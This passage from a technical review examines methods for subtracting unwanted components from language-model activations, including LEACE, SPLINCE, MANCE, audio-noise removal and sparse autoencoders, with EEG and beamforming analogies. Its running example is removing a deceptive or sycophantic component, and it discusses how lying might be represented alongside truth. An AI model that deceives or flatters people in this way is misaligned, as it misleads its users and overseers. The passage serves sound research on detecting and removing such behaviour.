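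ICA isn't always better than regression. Hoffmann and Falkenstein (2008), in *The Correction of Eye Blink Artefacts in the EEG*, studied only spontaneous blinks, in 16 people who looked at a cross for ten minutes. Plain regression did about as well as ICA, and slightly better when measured by how much information the corrected EEG still shared with the eye channel. But that measure favours regression, because the least-squares fit reduces dependence on the eye channel whether it comes from blinks or from brain activity. In simulations with a known clean signal, ICA was almost perfect, and plain regression fell slightly behind when the size of the blinks varied. Blinks alone are close to a single source, so one weight per electrode is nearly enough to remove them.

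In *Hybrid ICA—Regression*, Mannan, Jeong and Kamran (2016) ran a simulation in which they added eye signals to 12 clean EEG recordings. Regression removed the eye signals more accurately than ICA, with a mean squared error of 9.1 after correction, compared with 14.8 for ICA. The eye signals came from a separate session, so any brain activity in them was unrelated to the EEG that the methods had to preserve. Regression therefore had a reference without leakage from that EEG, which real recordings lack. ICA had to separate the eye signals from all the brain activity using only 19 electrodes, and deleting a whole component also deleted the brain activity mixed into it.

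Mannan and colleagues' own method reduced the error to 2.0 by combining ICA with regression. It used ICA to find the eye-related components, cut out their largest peaks, and then regressed the eye channels out of them. Leaving the other components untouched limited how much brain activity the regression could remove. The simulation used a clean reference, so it doesn't show how much of this advantage would remain in real recordings.

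*Optimizing EEG Signal Integrity* (Ronca, Capotorto and colleagues, 2024) suggests ICA for recordings with more than about 40 channels. It describes identifying the eye components either by expert inspection or by automated tests, such as correlation with an eye channel.

An activation has far more than 40 entries, but EEG has an advantage that is harder to reproduce. The eyes and brain are physically separate, and their voltages add almost linearly at the scalp. Their activity isn't completely independent, since the brain plans eye movements and responds to what the eyes see, and Plöchl and colleagues warn that no correction can remove this relationship. In a language model, the deceptive and wanted components would come from the same layers working on the same text, so they probably depend on each other much more.

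Finding an equivalent of the eye tracker looks easier. Ren and colleagues' test detects lying without using activations, so a researcher could use it to look for components that are more active when the model lies. This could identify a deceptive component only if the decomposition had already separated it from the rest, and it would also pick out any wanted component that is more active during lies.

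## What do labelled examples remove from activations?

Researchers rarely have a recording of the unwanted component alone, but they often have labels. They can sort answers into honest and dishonest ones, or run the same question under two instructions, and record the activations each time. A label is a crude reference signal because it usually takes only the values 0 and 1, so it can't show how strongly the behaviour is present. It also correlates with anything else that differs between the two groups. Most methods use labels only to fit an edit, then apply it to new activations without labels.

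### Contaminated contrasts

Now suppose $p$ and $q$ are at right angles and the contrast direction is $q + 0.3p$. This happens if the difference between the groups in average wanted strength $t$ is 0.3 times the difference in average unwanted strength $u$. The squared length of the contrast is 1.09, so its squared cosine with $p$ is $0.09/1.09 = 0.083$. Projecting out the contrast direction removes 8.3% of the wanted power and leaves 8.3% of the unwanted power.

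The two remainders also lie on the same line. In the plane of $p$ and $q$, only one direction remains after the projection, and the reading along it is $0.96t - 0.29u$. No later edit can recover the contribution of $u$ from that number alone.

If the wanted component has a hundred times the power of the unwanted one, 8.3% of it is more than eight times the unwanted component's total power, so leaving the activation alone would have been better. A small imbalance is enough to cause this. Suppose $u$ has a standard deviation of 1 and its average differs by 1 between the groups, while $t$ has a standard deviation of 10. A difference of 0.3 in the average of $t$ is then only 3% of its standard deviation. With fewer than about 2,200 examples in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference that large. A real activation also has many wanted directions, each with its own sampling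 error.

Contrast pairs reduce the sampling error. If a researcher runs each question under both instructions and subtracts one activation from the other, any computation the two runs share cancels exactly. But any wanted computation that only the instruction to mislead causes remains in the difference, however many pairs the researcher uses.

### The smallest edit that hides a label

Least-squares concept erasure is a more careful method than projecting out the contrast. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives it in closed form. The method removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the label, and otherwise changes the activations as little as possible.

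The method relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every label group has the same mean activation. If the means are equal, any linear score has the same average in every group. Under a convex loss, such as the logistic loss that most probes use, replacing each example's score with its group's average can't increase the average loss. This replacement gives every example the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

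For a label with two values, let $d$ be the difference between the group means, $m$ the overall mean and $C$ the covariance of all the activations. The edit subtracts $M(x - m)$ from each activation $x$, for some matrix $M$. The means become equal if $Md = d$, and the average squared size of the edit is the trace of $MCM^\top$. Each row of $M$ can be chosen separately. Row $i$, written as a vector $r$, has to minimise $r^\top C\, r$ subject to $r^\top d = d_i$. Apart from the $d_i$ in place of 1, this is the problem that gave the Capon weights, so the solution is $d_i\, C^{-1}d/(d^\top C^{-1} d)$. Putting the rows together gives

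$$x' = x - \frac{d\, d^\top C^{-1}(x - m)}{d^\top C^{-1} d}$$

For labels with more than two values, LEACE whitens the activations, projects out every direction that covaries with the label, and undoes the whitening. Belrose and colleagues prove that this edit is also the smallest under any other quadratic measure of size, including those that weight each direction by how much activations normally vary along it.

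### LEACE as a Capon filter

The formula is easier to interpret if we separate out the weights:

$$x' = x - \left[w^\top (x-m)\right] d, \qquad w = \frac{C^{-1}d}{d^\top C^{-1}d}$$

These are exactly the Capon weights for a source with response $d$. LEACE therefore estimates the strength of the unwanted component with a beamformer aimed at it, then subtracts that much of $d$. Here the wanted computation is treated as interference. The filter suppresses as much of it as possible, and the remainder in the output is leakage.

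In an example from Belrose and colleagues, an activation has two entries, $x_1$ and $x_1 + z$. The label $z$ and the unrelated variable $x_1$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. The contrast between labels lies along the second entry, so an orthogonal projection deletes that entry, at an average squared change of 2. LEACE subtracts the first entry from the second to get $z$, then removes $z$ from the second entry. This leaves $(x_1, x_1)$, at an average squared change of 1. LEACE recovers the activation without the label exactly because a weighted sum of the entries equals the label. If the wanted computation instead varied equally in all directions, the weights $w$ would be parallel to the contrast $d$, and LEACE would be the orthogonal projection.

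This dependence on the covariance matters a lot when the contrast is contaminated. Suppose again that $d = q + 0.3p$, and that $t$ and $u$ are independent within each group, with variances $S$ and $N$. The table gives the average squared distance within a group between the edited activation and the wanted component $t\,p$, as a multiple of $N$.

| Edit | $S = N$ | $S = 100N$ | $N = 100S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
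| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Projecting out the contrast | 0.17 | 8.3 | 0.08 |
| LEACE | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

In the middle column, which is probably closest to real activations, LEACE removes nearly all of the error that the projection causes. Its weights give a reading of about $u + 0.003t$, so it loses almost none of the wanted component. The remaining error comes from subtracting that reading along $q + 0.3p$ instead of $q$, which puts $-0.3u$ into the wanted direction. A probe for the label can't detect this, because the groups' averages of $t$ differ by 0.3 and the added $-0.3u$ cancels that difference exactly. But $u$ also varies within each group, and that variation now adds error to the reading of $t$.

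In the right-hand column the unwanted component is strong, and LEACE does badly for the same reason that an array with a slightly wrong response cancels its own target. The filter is aimed at $q + 0.3p$, so it suppresses the strong component along $q$ as interference. Subtracting the filter's reading, $0.1u + 3t$, leaves 81% of the unwanted power and adds an error with almost ten times the wanted component's power. LEACE still meets its guarantee because the group means are equal.

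### The label itself as a reference

Belrose and colleagues also derive the best edit for someone who knows the label of every activation, including new ones:

$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{-1}\,(z - E[z])$$

Here $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between the activation and the label, and $\Sigma_{zz}$ is the label's own covariance. This is a noise canceller. Each entry of the activation is a primary input, the label is the reference, and for a two-valued label the weight on entry $i$ is its covariance with the label divided by the label's variance, which is the Wiener solution for a single weight. If a fraction $\pi$ of the examples have $z = 1$ and the rest have $z = 0$, the edit simplifies to

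$$x' = x - (z - \pi)\,d$$

It moves each group's mean to the overall mean and changes nothing else.

The label's flaw as a reference is the safer of the two, because it leaves unwanted variance in place rather than removing much of the wanted strength. In the contaminated example with equal groups and $S = 100N$, the unwanted strength has a variance of 1 within the groups and 0.25 between them. The label can account only for the variance between groups, so 80% of the unwanted variance remains. The canceller also removes the part of the wanted strength that the label predicts, but this is only about 0.02% of the wanted variance.

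Nobody has such labels for new answers, or there would be little need for a method that detects the behaviour from activations. LEACE replaces the label with a prediction. The best linear prediction of $z - \pi$ from the activation is $\pi(1-\pi)\,d^\top C^{-1}(x-m)$, and it explains a fraction

$$R^2 = \pi(1-\pi)\,d^\top C^{-1}d$$

of the label's variance. Subtracting $d$ times this prediction would leave a fraction $1 - R^2$ of the difference between the means. LEACE divides the prediction by $R^2$ to remove all of it. On average its squared edit is therefore $1/R^2$ times as large as the edit that uses the true label.

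In the example, $R^2$ is 0.2, so LEACE's edit is five times as large. Nearly all of the extra change is useful, because it removes the variation of $u$ within each group, which the label doesn't capture. But $R^2$ can also be low because wanted computation obscures the label, and then the extra change is leakage. A linear probe's score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### What happened to the models

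Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They removed gender from its activations for short biographies and measured how well a classifier could predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from the edited data used to fit the eraser.

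They also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at the input of every layer in seven language models. They fitted the edits in layer order, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An orthogonal projection that erases the same labels raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than guessing each token from its overall frequency (2.90).

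Predicting the next word depends partly on whether it should be a noun, so successful removal should account for some of the loss. It doesn't explain the 1.5-bit difference between the two methods, since both remove everything a linear classifier could use. That difference is mostly unintended damage from the cruder projection. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the losses were 3.20 and 4.69, so even LEACE left the model worse than guessing by frequency.

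At a few layers, LEACE made the activations grow until the computation broke down. This happened because LEACE is an oblique projection, which, unlike an orthogonal one, can lengthen vectors. Capon weights can amplify noise in the same way. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by mixing in enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising, which still leaves the group means equal.

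### When the label is related to the task

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used for fitting. It also concerns the two label groups as wholes, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be the wrong requirement. In one case, which uses activations from chest X-rays, the goal is to remove information about whether the patient has a chest tube but keep information about whether the patient has a collapsed lung. The two are strongly related because doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes.

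Ideally, an edit would leave the diagnosis intact and remove any further information about the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the mean activation would then be the same with and without a tube. Call these means $\mu_1$ for patients with a collapsed lung and $\mu_0$ for the rest. If a fraction $\pi_1$ of the patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, and a fraction $\pi_0$ of those without a tube do, the overall means of the two tube groups still differ by

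$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

LEACE requires this to be zero, which happens only if tubes and collapsed lungs are unrelated or if $\mu_1 = \mu_0$. In the second case, a linear classifier can no longer recover the diagnosis. Otherwise, an edit that keeps a linear trace of the diagnosis and makes the tube groups equal overall must leave a difference between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis.

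The same arithmetic applies to a behaviour. Suppose 70% of dishonest answers and 30% of honest ones involve recalling a particular fact. After a perfect edit, a probe that detects the recall could still predict dishonesty with a score of 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. If the probe scores 0.5, the edit has either removed more than the behaviour or left some of the behaviour in place, which offsets the recall.

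He and colleagues checked this on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four vision models. After LEACE, information about the unwanted attribute remained within the task groups in all four models, and the loss in task accuracy followed their formula. On the X-rays, they tried a variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to LEACE, and any extra information it left about tubes within each diagnosis stayed within a small preset margin. The variant needs labels for both the wanted and the unwanted information.

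### Sparing a known direction

In the original two-dimensional example, $q = (1,0)$ and $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. The oblique projection estimates the unwanted strength with the weights $(1, -0.75)$, whose dot product with $p$ is zero, and it returns $(6, 8)$ in every row of the table.

Now suppose someone estimates $p$ as $(0.8, 0.6)$, which is 16 degrees off. The weights become $(1, -1.33)$, and every activation in the table turns into $(10.7, 8)$. The unwanted component is gone, but the result misses the wanted $(6, 8)$ by 4.7, compared with 6 for the orthogonal projection. If the estimate is more than about 19 degrees too close to $q$, the oblique projection misses by more than the orthogonal one.

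LEACE can find the right weights here without being given $p$, as long as $t$ and $u$ are uncorrelated and $d$ is exactly $q$, because the covariance then shows which direction to avoid. With many wanted directions or a contaminated contrast, it has to compromise, and the covariance doesn't show which wanted directions matter. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) found that existing removal methods often remove part of the desirable features too.

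A later method, SPLINCE, uses a second label to say what should survive. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, start from the covariance $c$ between the activations and a task label, such as profession. Their edit has to make the group means for the unwanted label equal and leave $c$ exactly as it was. For two-valued labels, the argument that gave LEACE now gives

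$$x' = x - \left[\tilde w^\top(x-m)\right]d, \qquad \tilde w = \frac{C^{-1}(d - \kappa c)}{d^\top C^{-1}(d-\kappa c)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d^\top C^{-1}c}{c^\top C^{-1}c}$$

The weights $\tilde w$ still have an inner product of 1 with $d$, but now have an inner product of 0 with $c$. In array processing, this is a Capon filter with an added constraint that blocks the task direction. Holstege and colleagues prove that the projection is the unique smallest edit that meets both requirements. LEACE instead changes the task covariance by $(w^\top c)\,d$, which is zero only if the linear predictions of the two labels are uncorrelated.

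The protection makes the edit larger. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the best linear predictions of the two labels, the average squared edit is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times LEACE's. At a correlation of 0.9 this factor is 5.3, and at 1 no solution exists.

In the contaminated example, suppose the task label identifies the wanted direction $p$ exactly. The weights are then $q$, and the reading is $u$ with no leakage. The error is 0.09 in all three columns of the table because SPLINCE still subtracts its reading along the contaminated direction $q + 0.3p$.

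Holstege and colleagues tested the method on predicting professions from biographies and on WinoBias, a set of sentences that test whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide who a pronoun refers to. The method removed gender information with less damage to the main task than earlier erasure methods. They also report failures when they applied the projection at several layers.

Another of their theorems explains why such comparisons can be misleading. Orthogonal projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all delete the same direction, $d$, and differ only in what they do to the rest. Applying any one of them, $P_2$, to a centred activation $x$ changes it only by a multiple of $d$. Either of the others, $P_1$, would delete that multiple anyway, so $P_1 x = P_1 P_2 x$. A linear classifier can therefore get from $P_2x$ whatever it could get from $P_1x$, using different weights. If researchers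 retrain the final classifier after the edit, without a penalty on large weights, all three methods lead to identical predictions. The later layers of a language model aren't retrained, so the choice of projection matters there, but a test with a freshly trained probe won't show the difference.

SPLINCE is also subject to the limit He and colleagues proved. It keeps the task signal and makes the groups equal overall, so if the task and group labels are related, it must leave a difference between the groups among examples with the same task label.

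### Staying near natural activations

Giving the labelled groups the same mean activation hides the label only from linear classifiers. If one group's activations are more spread out in some direction, a small neural network can still tell the groups apart. Removing this information takes larger edits or more of them, which are more likely to damage other information, including information nobody has labelled.

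Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to limit the damage without knowing what needs protecting. They assume that activations from real inputs fill only a thin, curved region of the space, and that an edit does less harm if it stays within that region. MANCE trains a small network to predict the unwanted label and finds the direction to move each activation to weaken that prediction. It then finds the activation's nearest unedited neighbours and uses principal component analysis to identify the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the move that lies along those directions, giving more weight to those with more variation, and limits each step to a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. It repeats this for 60 rounds, retraining the network every eight rounds.

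The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then projects out the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. Of these, 39 used text, with 13 language models and three labels: sycophancy, gender and safety. The other 80 used photographs, with 40 facial attributes and two sets of control attributes for each.

In each setting, they trained a new network to predict the erased label and measured how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common value. They also measured how much accuracy a probe lost on a control label, such as profession, and set limits on that loss. The table shows the results for text.

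| Method | Points above guessing, control loss up to 1 point | Settings within that limit | Points above guessing, control loss up to 3 points | Settings within that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 of 39 | 18.6 | 39 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction on directions | 5.7 | 20 of 39 | 9.8 | 30 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 0.0 | 37 of 39 |

LEACE leaves a good deal that a nonlinear classifier can still detect. The method in the second row took full steps of the same relative size in any direction. It removed less and exceeded the damage limit much more often, which is good evidence that staying near natural activations helps. This result also fits Nguyen and colleagues' earlier finding that changes do less harm in directions where activations normally vary a lot.

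The zeros should be read with some caution. For each method, Avitan and colleagues report the round whose accuracy was closest to guessing within the damage limit, and they appear to have chosen it on the same test data they report. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so picking the best of 60 rounds will often give a figure near zero by luck. LEACE has only one round. Choosing the round this way may explain the difference between 1 and 0, but not a gap of 18 points.

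Correlation between the labels made the problem harder, as the theory of noise cancelling would predict. In the photographs, MANCE++ kept the control loss within one point for 39 of the 40 attributes when the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the five most correlated. In the text settings, gender was the hardest label to remove without affecting its control, profession, which is strongly correlated with it.

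Sycophancy was easy to remove. After LEACE and the variance step, a new network predicted it with an accuracy of 0.563, compared with 0.560 for guessing, so the 60 rounds weren't needed. This is encouraging for subtraction because sycophancy is the closest of the three labels to dishonesty. But the experiments only edited stored activations and trained probes on them. They didn't put the edited activations back into the models, so they don't show whether the models would flatter people less or answer as well as before. An edited activation can also stay in the natural region and still be wrong, if it resembles one the model would produce when answering a different question.

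### When researchers can record the noise alone

Audio language models take sound as input and answer questions about it. Background noise in that input is much better suited to subtraction than a behaviour is, because noise is a separate sound that researchers can record without speech or music.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SEE*, used this in a method called SEEN. They played 50 clips of pure noise to each of three models and recorded the activations in the later layers of the part that processes sound. They averaged each clip over time and found the main directions in which the averages varied. Clean recordings gave a second set of main directions. They kept a noise direction only if its cosine with every clean direction was below 0.1. When the model runs on new audio, SEEN projects out the kept noise directions.

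The test used noise at ten times the power of the recording, with 300 questions each about music, other sounds and speech. The score is the share of answers that match the model's answers to the clean, untreated audio.

| Model and task | Noisy audio, untreated | Noisy audio, SEEN | Clean audio, SEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM, music | 84.3% | 85.0% | 99.0% |
| MiniCPM, sounds | 74.3% | 75.3% | 98.7% |
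| MiniCPM, speech | 79.7% | 80.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen, music | 76.0% | 77.0% | 97.7% |
| Qwen, sounds | 70.7% | 72.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen, speech | 77.7% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| StepAudio, music | 82.3% | 82.7% | 98.0% |
| StepAudio, sounds | 77.7% | 78.3% | 99.0% |
| StepAudio, speech | 73.3% | 74.0% | 96.3% |

SEEN improved every score on noisy audio, but only by 0.3 to 1.3 points, or roughly one to four questions out of 300. On clean audio, where the untreated score is 100% by definition, it changed 0.3% to 3.7% of the answers. The average gain on noisy audio is 0.7 points and the average loss on clean audio is 1.6, so using SEEN all the time would raise the overall score only if at least about 70% of inputs were this noisy. Zhang and colleagues report an average advantage of 6.7% over existing denoisers, but in these nine tests none of the four denoisers did better than leaving the noisy audio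 alone.

SEEN looks far more successful on its own measure of noise, which is the share of an activation's power along the noise directions, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence because the method deletes those same directions. For Qwen on music, the measure fell from 2.46 to 0.015 on the paper's scale.

SEEN suggests that the gains are small because loud noise destroys information before it reaches the activations, and subtraction can't restore it. The geometry may also contribute. A noise direction can have a cosine just below 0.1 with each of 20 clean directions and still have nearly 20% of its squared length in the space that the clean recordings use. SEEN also uses an orthogonal projection, although its clean and noise-only recordings would have allowed an oblique one.

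The noise clips also fall short of a full reference signal, because they show only which directions noise tends to occupy. A second microphone would record the noise present at each moment. SEEN has to estimate the noise's current strength from the mixed activation, which allows leakage. Speech and noise add in the air, but the model's layers are nonlinear, so noise under speech may not produce the same activations as noise alone.

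## Do sparse autoencoders and steering vectors find the true component?

Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* without first deciding which component to look for, as they must when they label answers or record noise. This small network breaks activations into many parts at once, and researchers then search the parts for one that matches the behaviour. The method is blind separation with more sources than readings, so it relies on only a few sources being active at a time to determine their strengths.

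### What a sparse autoencoder computes

For an activation $x$, the network computes a code $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction of length 1, called an *atom*. The matching entry of $z$ is the atom's strength, and the function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. In the popular TopK version, $\sigma$ keeps only the $k$ largest. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat x$. To subtract a behaviour, a researcher picks an atom $D_j$ that seems to stand for it and removes $z_j D_j$ from the activation.

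Sparse autoencoders usually have many more atoms than the activations have dimensions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used 4,096 atoms for the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and allowed 40 atoms per activation.

The earlier example with three sources and two readings, $x_1 = s_1 + s_3$ and $x_2 = s_2 + s_3$, shows how sparsity helps. If only one source can be active, readings of $(3, 3)$ must come from $s_3 = 3$. If two can be active, $s_1 = s_2 = 3$ fits equally well, so the readings no longer determine the sources.

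### When the strengths are unique

Suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ active atoms, give the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent (the *spark condition*), the difference must be zero, so the code is unique. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou, 2026) uses this condition to prove that sparse dictionary learning can recover the individual variables behind a trained network's representation even when the representation has too few dimensions for them.

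Checking every set of $2k$ atoms is hopeless, so a cruder test uses the *coherence* $\mu$, the largest cosine (ignoring sign) between any two atoms. Any $2k$ atoms are independent if $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, which gives

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Dictionaries of the usual size can't pass this test. With $K$ atoms in $N$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between distinct atoms is at least $(K-N)/(N(K-1))$. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions that is about 0.001, so some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.033. The guarantee then covers at most 15 active atoms, well short of 40. This is a worst-case bound, and codes are often unique far beyond it when the atoms point in random directions, but a model's atoms don't. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because the models' features are correlated.

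Nelson and colleagues prove that the code can be undetermined even when the dictionary is known perfectly. A version of their construction uses four atoms in a plane: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1,2)/\sqrt5$. The activation $(3,3)$ is 3 times the first atom plus 3 times the second, or $\sqrt5$ times the third plus $\sqrt5$ times the fourth. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly with two atoms. Subtracting the first atom's contribution leaves $(0,3)$ under the first code but changes nothing under the second, where that atom isn't active.

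Their positive theorem asks for less than the classical conditions. For any two codes that actually occur, the atoms active in either must be nearly at right angles to each other, in the sense that

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every $z$ built from those atoms. The data must also be varied. Atoms have to occur in enough different combinations, and when a set of atoms is active, their strengths have to vary freely. Two autoencoders that meet these conditions and reconstruct the activations well must then have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. (While checking the proof in the proof language Lean, Nelson and colleagues found their original variety assumption too weak. A stronger one repaired the theorem.) The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero along with the reconstruction error. On Pythia, though, that error was still 15 to 18% of the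 activation's power.

### A training method with a recovery guarantee

Agreement between two training runs doesn't show that either is right. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, instead assume that true features exist and prove that a training method finds them. In their model, each activation is a weighted sum of a few of $n$ features, with weights that are never negative. Their conditions are:

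- No activation contains more than a fixed number $s$ of features.
- A feature that is present has, on average, a substantial weight.
- Among the examples that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below $1/\sqrt n$.
- The features are nearly at right angles.

Under these conditions the features are identifiable, except that another valid solution may split each feature into several. The third condition is very demanding. With a million features, its limit of $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.1%. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens and unrelated to everything else violates it, because whenever any other feature is active, there is a 1% chance that this one is too. Real dictionaries contain atoms that are active much more often. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) cites a study of Google's Gemma 2 that found atoms active on 10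 to 50% of examples.

The recovery theorem adds further assumptions. The features point in random directions, all of them occur about equally often, and the autoencoder is wide enough. Each neuron has a negative bias that keeps it silent on most examples. After a fixed number of training steps, with high probability, every feature has its own neuron whose cosine with it is close to 1. The theorem covers a simplified version of the method that trains each neuron independently, and it needs roughly

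$$M \ge n\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/h^2}$$

neurons, where $p$ is the share of examples on which a neuron fires and $h$ is the weight that a feature reaches reasonably often. If each example contains three equally strong features, $h^2 = 1/3$, and $p = 0.01$ requires a million neurons per feature. In simulations about three per feature were enough, because neurons trained together avoid learning the same thing.

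The predicted co-occurrence limit was more accurate. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery collapsed as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. The basic method also missed many of the rarer features when half the features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the others. A version that gives groups of neurons different target frequencies did better. A behaviour that a model shows only occasionally may therefore be among the last things an autoencoder finds, although rarity made it easier to find with kurtosis.

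Chen and colleagues also trained the grouped version on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where nobody knows the true features. It reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and gave more consistent atoms across three random starts. An older method that penalises the sum of the strengths was even more consistent in three of four comparisons, but reconstructed activations less well.

### Do two runs find the same atoms?

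Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the atoms stay the same when only the random initialization changes. Frequent, clear-cut atoms tend to be more stable than rare ones. Nelson and colleagues tried three changes to TopK. They allowed negative strengths so that one atom can represent both directions along a line, added a penalty that pushes apart atoms that are likely to be confused, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

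The table compares pairs of runs. *Overlap* is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the two dictionaries. *Code error* is the difference between the two codes relative to their size. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random atoms.

| Method | Synthetic: atom cosine | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: atom cosine | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: code error |
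|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.49 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% | 0.21 |
| Also with penalty | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% | 0.26 |
| Also with five-step encoder | 1.00 | 100% | 0.80 | 38% | 0.30 |

The full cure works almost perfectly on synthetic data, even in cases well outside those the worst-case bound covers. On Pythia it gives the best reconstruction, but its atoms are no more stable than TopK's. An overlap of 40% means that two runs share about 23 of the 40 atoms each uses for an activation. The code error still fell from 0.49 to 0.30, so the remaining disagreements are mostly about weaker atoms. Nearly all the benefit comes from allowing negative strengths. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to the difficulty of the training problem.

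In one benchmark, more stable atoms weren't better for subtraction. The benchmark tests whether switching off atoms removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. TopK scored 0.38, while the full cure, whose atoms are more stable, scored 0.29. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test favours TopK because a zero in TopK clearly means that an atom is absent.

### Which sources get an atom of their own

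Some errors would appear in every run because they make the training objective smaller. Dorrell studies an ideal autoencoder that minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, with no negative strengths allowed. He asks which sets of atoms no small change could improve. For two atoms at an angle $\theta$, with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ that are zero in some examples, one necessary condition is

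$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \text{range of } \frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\bar z_2} \text{ over the examples with } z_1 = 0$$

where $\bar z_2$ is the average of $z_2$. The same must hold with the two atoms swapped. If each strength covers its full range while the other is zero, any angle is allowed, and the two sources can keep separate atoms. They can even be correlated, provided they sometimes occur apart. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives a condition of a similar kind, called tight scattering, which is both necessary and sufficient for a related autoencoder to give every neuron exactly one source.

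Hierarchical concepts don't meet the condition. Suppose one atom stands for dogs and another for labradors. When the dog atom is zero, the labrador atom is always zero too, so the range shrinks to the single value $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two atoms identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both as separate, overlapping concepts.

The penalty is lower when a single atom represents both the dog and labrador components. Let $p$ be the dog direction and $q$ the extra labrador direction, both unit vectors at right angles, so that a labrador gives the activation $p + q$. Two separate atoms would need strengths of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. One atom along $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ needs a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The dictionary therefore ends up with an atom $p$ for all other dogs and a combined atom for labradors. Researchers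 call this *absorption*, because the specific atom has absorbed the general one. Subtracting the labrador atom also removes the dog component.

Deception may well have the same structure. A deceptive model represents the truth by definition, so if $p$ is a direction that tracks the truth, it is active whenever the deceptive component $q$ is. It may also be active in honest answers. An optimal dictionary would then give deceptive answers a single atom for $p + q$, and subtracting it would remove the information needed for an honest answer. Subtraction would leave honest answers unchanged because that atom is inactive in them, which is an advantage over projection. The argument is weaker if different atoms represent different truths, so that none of them is active in every deception.

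Even a source that meets the condition can lose its own atom when the dictionary grows. For example, an atom for mathematics may split into atoms for geometry and topology. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, an optimal solution needs only one active atom per example, aligned with that example, and so no longer separates the sources.

Dorrell tested an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model. On web text like its training data, none of about 14 million pairs of atoms violated the condition, but some did on French text, German text and computer code. This shows that the autoencoder was close to optimal for its training data, but not that it matched the model's own components. The same test could serve as a quick check before anyone applies a dictionary trained on ordinary text to transcripts of a model lying.

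### Subtracting a behaviour that is split over several atoms

Suppose a deceptive answer gives the activation $q + r_i$, where $q$ is the unwanted component and $r_i$ represents one of ten equally common topics. These eleven vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A wide dictionary may contain ten atoms $(q + r_i)/\sqrt2$, each for deception about one topic. The table gives averages over deceptive answers and ignores the fact that the sparsity penalty makes the atoms' strengths slightly too small.

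| Edit | Unwanted power left | Error in the topic, as a share of its power |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a single atom for $q$, if there were one | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract one of the ten split atoms | 90% | 10% |
| Subtract all ten split atoms | 0% | 100% |
| Project out the average of the ten split atoms | 0% | 10% |

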